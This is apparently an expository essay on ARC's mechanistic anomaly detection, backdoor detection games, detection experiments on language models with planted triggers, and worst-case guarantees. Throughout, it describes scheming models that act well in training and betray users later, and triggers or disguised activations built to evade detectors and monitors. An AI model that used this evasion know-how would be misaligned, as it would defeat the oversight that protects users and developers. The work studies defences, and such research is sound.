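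ARC also discussed a version that deletes parts of the AI's plan. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, removing half of its actions may lead to a theft, but the sensors should still agree. If it is tampering with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. Matolcsi considers this clever but says it fails when a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them. Removing half of the defence then also makes the cameras disagree, so the detector flags an honest AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, in which case removing some of its own actions might never make the sensors disagree.

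### A model that always acts for the same reason

A scheming model behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. Christiano hopes that a detector would flag the moment such a model turns on its users. Matolcsi objects that the model's reason hasn't changed, because in both training and deployment it does whatever best serves its long-term goals. An explanation this general also covers the betrayal, so the detector would miss it, while a much narrower explanation would cause false alarms on harmless new inputs.

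Christiano replies that, in training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. In the betrayal, that decision changes. An explanation that treats honesty as fixed can therefore account for all the variation in training, but it doesn't cover the betrayal. One such explanation is enough for the detector to flag the input, even if a broader explanation does cover the betrayal.

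This seems right for a model that never believed during training that it could succeed. Its belief that it now can would be new, and a full account of its decision would have to include that belief. The reply is weaker if the model was already taking small, unnoticed opportunities to act against its users during training, because the explanation would then have to cover the decision to do so. The strict rule that catches the betrayal is also more likely to flag harmless novelties.

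### A slow, trusted model as the standard

ARC often studies an easier problem, which it calls safe distillation, in which anomalies are clearly defined. Developers have a trusted model T that is too slow for regular use and a fast model U that they don't trust. An anomaly is any input on which U gives a different answer from T, and the detector has to detect it in about the time U takes to run.

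ARC proposes to explain why U and T agree in training, then use U's internal computation on a new input to estimate what T would have answered. This is possible in principle because U solves the same problem and may compute the right answer internally before giving a different one.

Matolcsi doubts that this approach can work in general. Suppose T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and U is a neural network that usually finds the same move. Matolcsi can't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search in order to detect when U deliberately plays badly. The problem is harder if T writes long chains of reasoning, searches the web or consults people, because the reasons T and U agree then include facts about the web and those people.

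A developer could instead run T on a random sample of U's answers. This gives a good estimate of how often the two disagree, but checking one answer in 1,000 gives only a 0.1% chance of catching a betrayal that happens once.

These disputes are hard to resolve because anomaly detection has no formal statement comparable to the matching sampling principle. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold. The researcher listed anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan.

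### The backdoor game

Part of the problem can be stated exactly. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger, and normally on almost all others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker, who inserts a backdoor, and a defender, who has to recognize the trigger. The players agree on a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game then goes as follows.

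1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x* but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

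The defender sees the function's complete description, its output on the given input, and as many random examples as the defender has time to draw, but not the other function.

Having the input makes the defender's task much easier. Goldwasser, Kim and others proved in 2022 that someone can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no fast algorithm can detect from the model alone. In the game, the defender only has to recognize a trigger when one arrives.

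If the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ, its false-alarm rate and its miss rate are each at most 2δ, because each case occurs half the time. An average over training inputs doesn't provide this limit on misses. But the limit depends on how the game chooses the trigger.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. Even a random trigger isn't enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could make f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a random function of this kind and an unrelated input, so it could only guess.

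With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, this is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is one minus an amount proportional to dε, but never less than one half.

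The defender does this by learning a new function from about 1/(5ε) random examples of the received function. Such a sample has at most about a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ, so the new function usually resembles the original. The defender learns many functions this way and takes a vote of their outputs on the given input. If the result differs from the received function's output, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. When d is one million and ε is one in a billion, the constants in the proof give the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning, using about 200 million examples for each learned function.

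This general strategy takes exponential time. A fast version exists for any class that fast algorithms can learn from random examples. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, although the clearest proof of this assumes that every program has access to a shared random function.

For circuits of polynomial size, there is no fast defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs depend on a secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker alters the key so that it no longer determines the output on that input, writes the opposite output into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The two circuits differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, a fraction far smaller than 1/d, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but a fast defender can barely do better than guessing.

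Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted with corrupted training data don't have this protection. The network has to recognize the trigger, so a defender with labelled examples can train another network of the same size to recognize it too. But having the weights doesn't give the defender those examples, and an attacker can make them hard to obtain by using rare or disguised triggers.

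ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that most trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so obfuscation may matter in a looser sense. It also suggests that a defender with the original secret key could detect the trigger in the circuit example by computing the correct answer and comparing, and that watching a network's training might help in a similar way.

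### A defence that looks at the mechanism

Decision trees allow a defence that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, follows the branch that matches the bit's value, and gives its answer at a leaf. On uniformly random inputs, the defender runs the tree once and flags the input if it ends at a very deep leaf.

Suppose the trigger ends at a leaf of depth j in f and depth k in f*. The two paths check at most j + k different bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of inputs follow both paths, and the functions disagree on all of them. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then j + k must be at least 60.

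Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender flags any input that ends at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf of f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million, so false alarms are rare. If the trigger reaches a shallower leaf of f*, it must reach a leaf deeper than 30 in f. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose f, so the probability of this is also below one in a million, and misses are rare too.

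An attacker who could choose the trigger would defeat this defence. They would start with a tree that treats some rare input as an exception, at a deep leaf, and create f* by removing the exception. That input, now the trigger, would end at an ordinary, shallow leaf. Examining the mechanism therefore isn't enough unless the attacker is also limited.

Anomalies are harder to detect in formulas than in trees. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats a natural defence, which is to flag an input if any gate receives a combination of values that is rare for random inputs. The original function is xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, and the backdoored formula differs from it only when xₙ is 0 and every other bit is 1. With 100 bits, that is one input in about 10³⁰. Yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible pair of values at least one eighth of the time, so the defence does not flag that input.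 Rewriting the formula in another form would reveal a part that is almost never active, but no general method for finding such a form is known.

### What a random trigger assumes away

In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said that current training methods are good at improving average performance but don't give good worst-case guarantees. This raises the worry that a model might behave well only while it believes it is in training, which the backdoor game is meant to help address. In the game, f represents the fully cooperative model, f* the deceptive model, and the trigger evidence that training is over.

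The voting defence works because a newly learned function is unlikely to share a backdoor at one random input. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, because the model reasons about its situation and acts when conditions are favourable. If ordinary training produced such a model, training another on similar data might produce the same deception with the same trigger, and all the voters could be wrong together. ARC concludes that the defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models.

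The size of ε is less of a problem. If a deceptive model often behaved differently from a cooperative one in training, ordinary training would correct it, so ε is probably small enough for a defence to exist in the statistical sense. But there is still no realistic limit on the attacker to replace the random trigger. ARC suggests limiting the attacker's computing time, requiring the trigger to pass a test that is slow to check, or giving the defender a record of the attacker's computations. The last option would match ARC's plan to watch the training.

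### Detection experiments

Researchers usually test a detector by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the detector finds it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the names linked to correct answers. The test used harder questions and new names.

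Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random anomalous input above a random normal one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among detectors that learned only from trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For arithmetic, the best detectors scored between 0.98 and 1 for both models. For judging the sentiment of a text, the best score was about 0.75, and for questions about city populations, the best score for Llama was 0.58. On both of these tasks, Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was a difference to detect. No detector worked well for every task and model.

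In an earlier version of the tasks, all normal prompts used one name and all anomalous prompts used another. Detection was easier in that version for nearly every task, probably because the detectors were recognizing the name rather than the faulty reasoning. A test with one obvious trigger can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that, in the group's earlier work, methods that measured how parts of the network affected the answer didn't consistently beat simpler methods that used only activations. Detectors also did better when they could compare a whole batch of test inputs than when they evaluated one at a time. Comparing a batch is useful for catching a repeated attack, but not for stopping a single catastrophic action before it happens.

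Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, achieved much better results by changing the weights instead of examining activations. Their method makes many small random changes to a trained model's weights. For each change, it records how much worse the model becomes at giving its original answer to the test input and at answering a set of trusted examples. If the model uses the same mechanisms for the test input as for the trusted examples, the two errors should rise and fall together.

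On language models with planted triggers, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. In one test, Gemma 2 2B gave a hostile reply if a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based methods. In another test, the model had been trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The method scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative.

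For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a score that subtracts the loss of accuracy on clean images from the reduction in successful attacks, then rescales the result so that doing nothing scores 0.5. For example, a defence that lowers an attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% were poisoned, it averaged 0.63 and the best earlier defence 0.59. Some of this decline may reflect weaker attacks, since a defence can't reduce an attack's success by much if the backdoor seldom works.

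These are strong results, but they don't establish a low miss rate at a usable false-alarm rate. In the image tests, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each attack's best score, which a defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do. They suggest that users could set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs, but that would mean 50 million alarms a day for a model with a billion daily uses. A high AUROC isn't enough either, because a detector can score 0.98 even if 2% of normal inputs look more suspicious than every anomaly. At that volume, the detector would have to raise at least 20 million false alarms a day to catch any anomalies.

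The attacks also weren't designed to defeat this method. The model with disguised activations was trained to evade detectors that examine activations, not one that changes weights, whereas the attacker in the backdoor game knows the defender's strategy. Keenan and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to work against other attacks. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal performance intact should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted examples, so its errors should vary independently of the errors on those examples. A scheming model may not fit this description, because it could use the same knowledge and planning for its betrayal as for its ordinary work.

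The method also needs trusted examples in which the model's internal mechanisms, as well as its outputs, are normal. Its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. But if a model schemes throughout training, every example of its good behaviour may come from the mechanism the detector is supposed to find.

A detector can have high accuracy and no false positives but still miss anomalies. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a detector that compares a model's replies with a safe baseline and checks the model's answers to questions with known answers. It was 92.5% accurate with no false positives, so every error was a miss. If half of the test cases were anomalous, it missed 15% of the anomalies. The detector also works only when a bad reply differs noticeably from a good one, so it would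 not help in Christiano's vault example, where the fake diamond looks exactly like the real one.

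## From guarantees on average to guarantees for every input

Turning an average guarantee into one for every input always takes an extra assumption. It can limit how much the inputs change, how complicated the correct answers are, or how far an attacker can move an input. It can also be that the average guarantee holds for every distribution, not just one.

### Limiting how much the inputs change

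Suppose a model fails with probability d on inputs from the distribution that its developers tested, and no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing. Then the model fails with probability at most kd in use. For example, if d is 10⁻⁶ and k is 1,000, it fails on at most one request in 1,000. Trevisan gives the same reasoning for Levin's domination condition.

Now suppose an attacker submits only one input, a trigger that had probability 2⁻⁴⁰ in testing. The trigger is now 2⁴⁰ times as likely, so k is about 1.1 × 10¹² and kd is about 1.1 million. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. To rule out failure on this input, the developers would need d to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, which is slightly less than one in a trillion.

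No better bound is possible from d and k alone. An attacker who knows the failing inputs can draw only from those. Each of them then becomes 1/d times as likely, and the model fails every time. With d = 10⁻⁶, a k of one million is enough for this attack.

Long inputs also make it hard to keep k small. Suppose a change in how people write makes each word of a certain 1,000-word prompt 10% more likely, given the words before it. The whole prompt becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴¹, times as likely. The model's failure rate may hardly change, but this bound can't show that.

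Developers can test on a broader distribution from the start. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs, which in the limit gives a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. But any particular 1,000-bit input then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and most of the catastrophic inputs in this distribution may be unlike anything the model will encounter.

### Recovering one answer from random inputs

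For some functions, one can work out the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose f is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and its inputs are lists of numbers modulo some fixed number. A program P computes f correctly on 99% of inputs. To find f(x) for an x on which P may be wrong, choose a random input r and compute

P(x + r) − P(r).

Both r and x + r are uniformly random, whatever x is. P is wrong on each with probability at most 1%, so the difference is wrong with probability at most 2%. The most common answer over 11 repetitions is wrong only if at least six of the results are wrong, which has probability less than 3 in 100 million.

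This holds for every x, including those on which P itself always fails. The remaining chance of error comes from the random choice of r, which an attacker who picks x can't influence.

Functions that allow this are called random self-reducible. The permanent is a more important example, and Rao (2020), in *Lecture 14*, gives a short proof. The permanent of an n × n matrix M is like its determinant but without the minus signs. Take the entries modulo a prime p larger than 3(n + 1), choose a random matrix X, and let

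f(t) = perm(M + tX).

Each product in the permanent has n factors, so f is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and any n + 1 values determine it. For t = 1, 2, …, n + 1, each matrix M + tX is uniformly random, so an algorithm that is right on most matrices will probably give all n + 1 values correctly. One can then calculate f(0), the permanent of M, from these values. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3).

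If the algorithm is wrong on at most 1/(3(n + 1)) of n × n matrices, the result is right with probability at least 2/3, and repetition raises that probability. For 10 × 10 matrices, the algorithm can be wrong on up to about 3% of them.

The permanent is therefore about as hard to compute on average as in the worst case. Computing it is as hard as any problem in #P, so a fast algorithm for nearly all random matrices would give a fast randomized algorithm for every counting problem in #P, as Feigenbaum and Fortnow point out in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*.

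The method needs exact answers, which limits its use for ARC's estimators. If the entries were real numbers and each value f(t) were slightly off, the formula for f(0) could multiply the error by 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is 7 for a 2 × 2 matrix and 2,047 for a 10 × 10 one. For the linear function, the error at most doubles.

### Why NP-complete problems probably don't allow this

Feigenbaum and Fortnow considered random self-reductions that choose all their queries before seeing any answers. They proved that if an NP-complete problem has one, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

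Their proof turns such a reduction into a way to convince a sceptic that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction makes 10 queries, each a random formula that is satisfiable with probability 1/2. The sceptic can know these probabilities in advance because they depend only on the length of the original formula. The sceptic generates 9,000 sets of queries and sends them to a prover, who says which queries are satisfiable and gives a satisfying assignment for each of those.

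The prover can pass off a satisfiable query as unsatisfiable, but not the reverse. If the original formula is satisfiable, a prover who wants to hide this has to lie at least once in almost every set. At least one of the 10 positions must then contain about 900 lies or more, which would reduce its count of satisfiable queries from the expected 4,500 or so to around 3,600 or fewer. The sceptic rejects any count below about 3,900, and an honest prover's count would almost never be that low. The protocol would therefore give short, checkable evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable, which implies the collapse.

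Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to reductions whose queries may depend on the input in more complicated ways. In *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Holenstein and Künzler (2013) note that, as a consequence, unless the hierarchy collapses, no procedure that fixes its queries in advance can correct every program for satisfiability that is right on most instances. A procedure might still be able to do this if it chose later queries based on earlier answers, or examined the program's code instead of only running it.

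Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved a similar limit for complete problems at every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy. But according to Bogdanov and Trevisan, worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent for some larger classes, such as PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Within NP, Miklós Ajtai found an exception in 1996 involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He described a problem about random lattices that is at least as hard as a version of finding the shortest vector in the worst lattice. Cryptographers have since based encryption on such problems, but the worst-case problems involved are probably not NP-complete.

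### Removing backdoors without detecting them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) applies the same idea to backdoors. In its example, a tax agency buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its seller has planted a backdoor that lets a fraudulent filing pass if the address is written slightly differently. The agency may be unable to detect the backdoor, but it could still remove its effect.

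The defence relies on an assumption about the correct labels rather than about the model. Suppose the correct label is nearly a linear function of n numbers, and inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. The defender wants a trustworthy label for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The formula for linear functions doesn't work, because adding a random vector to x* may give a point outside the region, where the model's accuracy is unknown.

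Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line with x*. Each point, taken separately, is uniformly distributed over the region, so the model is probably accurate on both. They then extend the line through the two labels to predict the label at x*, repeat the process with other points, and take the median prediction.

The drawback is that errors grow roughly in proportion to n. Suppose x* is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball. Half the ball's volume is in the outermost 0.7% of its radius, so the two random points are typically about 1% of the radius apart. Because x* is about 100 times as far from them as they are from each other, a small error in either label becomes about 100 times larger at x*. To guarantee an error of at most δ everywhere, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, or δ/2,000 when n is 100. For polynomials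 of higher degree, the errors grow much faster.

This defence removes the most doubtful assumption in ARC's backdoor game, which is that the trigger is random. The attacker can pick any input but does not control the distribution or the correct labels. However, the defence requires the correct labels to have a simple form. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for functions such as shallow decision trees, but nobody has found comparable structure in the right answers to a chatbot's prompts.

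The guarantee is also narrower than correctness. It ensures that the final label is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, and accurate on average. One standard Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for a safe model is whatever an honest training process would produce. That standard is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest seller, but it doesn't help if honest training can itself produce a deceptive model.

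### Averaging over noise around an input

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about the form of the correct answers, but its guarantee covers only small changes to an input. It takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label under this noise, and p₂ the probability of the next most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the returned label stays the same for every change to the input of length less than

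R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. With only two labels, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies, R is about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the classifier most sensitive to a given change. Changing the input moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of the original label falls fastest if the classifier divides the inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even then, in this example, a change of length 1 lowers the probability only from 99% to about 63%, so it is still the most likely label. As in smoothed analysis, the guarantee takes the worst case over the input's position and an average over noise.

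In practice, p₁ has to be estimated by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which takes 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, it can't certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ. When the samples don't establish that p₁ is above one half, the procedure abstains, much as an errorless algorithm answers "don't know".

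On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. At a radius of 2, the best figure was 19%. A change of length 1 can take one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. But a change of one step out of 255 to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 1.5, so the certificates cover only very slight changes to a whole image.

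*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this dependence on the number of dimensions. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still calls smoothing the state of the art for certifying images against changes of limited length. It is less clear how to apply smoothing to text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

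Smoothing also doesn't protect against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the classifier mislabel the chosen input and everything near it. This hardly changes average accuracy because the region is such a small share of all inputs. The smoothed classifier would then return the wrong label and certify that small changes to the input don't affect it. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the classifier at points from the whole distribution, where the attacker can't have corrupted many labels.

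### A guarantee for every distribution

If an average guarantee holds for every distribution, it leads to a guarantee for every input. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory. Suppose there are finitely many inputs x and finitely many explanations π, and err(π, x) is the error that an estimator makes on x when it uses π. The theorem states that

max over D of min over π of E_{x∼D}[err(π, x)] = min over Q of max over x of E_{π∼Q}[err(π, x)],

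where D is a distribution of inputs and Q is a distribution of explanations. On the left, an opponent picks D first and we respond with the best explanation. On the right, we pick a random mixture of explanations first and the opponent responds with the worst input. So if every distribution has an explanation with average error at most d, some mixture of explanations has expected error at most d on every input.

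For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 explanations, and each explanation fails on exactly one input, different for each explanation. In any distribution, some input has probability at most 1/1,000, so the explanation that fails only on that input has an average error of at most 1/1,000. Choosing an explanation uniformly at random gives a 1/1,000 chance of error on every input, whereas a fixed explanation would fail every time an attacker submitted its one bad input.

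A fixed list of explanations can even remove the need for randomness. Suppose a mixture has a failure rate of at most 1/1,000 on each of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of 100 bits. Draw 25 explanations from it and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong on a given input only if at least 13 of them fail, which has a probability below 10⁻³². There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs, so on average fewer than 0.02 of them get a wrong vote. Some list of 25 explanations must therefore give the right answer on every input. (For numerical estimates, a failure can mean missing by more than some tolerance, and the median replaces the vote.)

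This surprisingly strong conclusion depends on an equally strong premise. "Every distribution" includes those that concentrate on the hardest questions, and ARC doesn't expect short explanations to handle arbitrary questions. Its matching sampling principle covers only distributions that a fast procedure can sample. The theorem also implies that if no mixture of short explanations is accurate on every question, then there is some distribution of questions on which no short explanation is accurate on average. A worst-case guarantee is therefore exactly as hard to achieve as an average guarantee for the hardest distribution.

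The theorem also doesn't provide the mixture. A standard way to find one is to play the game repeatedly. In each round, the opponent gives more weight to inputs on which earlier explanations did badly, and we find an explanation that does well under the new weights. For 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 350,000 rounds are enough for the collected explanations to come within 0.01 of the guarantee. But the standard method stores a separate weight for each input, which is impossible for 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, and every round requires finding a new explanation.

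### Training a model against chosen distributions

ARC's plan for using its estimators is a game of this kind, with models in place of explanations. One side chooses a distribution of inputs to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, and training adjusts the model to minimize it. If no distribution gave a probability above d, no single input would either, because a distribution can put all its weight on one input. The developer would then have a worst-case guarantee, to the extent that the estimates and the catastrophe detector were reliable.

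Ordinary adversarial training is more limited because a red team, whose job is to make the model misbehave, must first find an input that causes a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the red team's procedure as a distribution over inputs. Even if the team almost never succeeds, its procedure may have a small probability of producing a catastrophic input. An estimator could measure that probability, and the model could then be trained to reduce it.

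Hilton's proposal to fill in unknown details at random shows how this could work for the model that waits until 2032. Suppose the model treats a fake newspaper article from that year as real only if three details are right, each with 1,000 options. A random article then has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, and a million random articles have only a 0.1% chance of including one that passes.

An estimator would not need that article. Hilton imagines it finding three neurons that each detect one detail, and finding that the model misbehaves if all three are active. It could then multiply the neurons' probabilities of being active, and training could remove that part of the network without anyone knowing what the world will be like in 2032.

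Matolcsi finds this idea promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. But Matolcsi doubts that a red team can describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic. It seems even harder to guess that a model will misbehave somewhere in a distribution without being able to give an example. When someone raised a similar concern during Hilton's talk, Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training depends on coming up with plausible situations. That is true, and random details make the task easier, but the red team still has to know which details to vary.

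Matolcsi also worries about training against an unreliable estimate. Training rewards anything that lowers the estimate, so it might change the network so that the estimate falls but the dangerous behaviour remains. In the three-neuron example, the model might learn to check the same details in a way the estimator doesn't detect. ARC's plan to monitor the whole training process is meant to prevent this, but it depends on an explainer that nobody has built.

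### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

Matolcsi's trigger against the plan comes from an example of Christiano's. It is the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is public although its factors are not. Suppose a model behaves perfectly until it sees the factors and then tries to seize power. The model can check them with a single multiplication, so testers can't fool it with false ones, but someone may eventually have enough computing power to find the real ones.

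A random prime of the right length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁵ of being one of the two factors. Limiting how much the input distribution changes does not help, because the correct factors would have to become around 10³⁰⁵ times as likely. Smoothing also fails. Changing any digit of a factor makes it wrong, so the noisy copies of the trigger would all look harmless.

The minimax argument covers this case only in principle. A model that is safe under every distribution is safe under the one that puts all its weight on the correct factors, but a red team can't write down that distribution without factoring the number. Under any distribution the red team can sample from today, the probability of catastrophe is around 10⁻³⁰⁵ or less, so Matolcsi expects training against such a distribution to achieve nothing.

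Hilton suggests that a red team might describe a distribution implicitly, by stating a condition that its inputs meet. One of Hilton's examples is inputs that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Nobody can find such inputs quickly, but an estimator might still be able to reason about them. For RSA-2048, the description could be "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". The only such numbers are the two primes, so the probability of catastrophe under this distribution is 1.

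To return that answer, the estimator would have to recognize that the condition in the description and the check inside the model are the same, but it wouldn't have to factor anything. Training would then have a large probability to reduce instead of one near 10⁻³⁰⁵.

This seems to be the best available answer to Matolcsi's objection, but it is only a suggestion, and it raises new problems. The estimator would have to find the probability of catastrophe given that the condition holds, which is the ratio of two extremely small probabilities. An estimate of zero for either would have a low squared error but be useless for calculating the ratio. The matching sampling principle also doesn't help, because it assumes a fast way to sample the inputs.

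The red team would also have to think of RSA-2048. The team could describe a broader distribution, such as correct solutions to a puzzle picked at random from a list of a million puzzles. If RSA-2048 were on the list, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, far easier to work with than 10⁻³⁰⁵. But a model could use a puzzle that isn't on anyone's list.

Some triggers can't be stated as a simple condition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mentions a model that predicts the future from "arcane sociological principles" and waits for a situation that the red team doesn't foresee. In such cases, ARC falls back on its hope of knowing as much about the inputs as the model does. Matolcsi replies that extracting expectations from a model that hides them is essentially the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.
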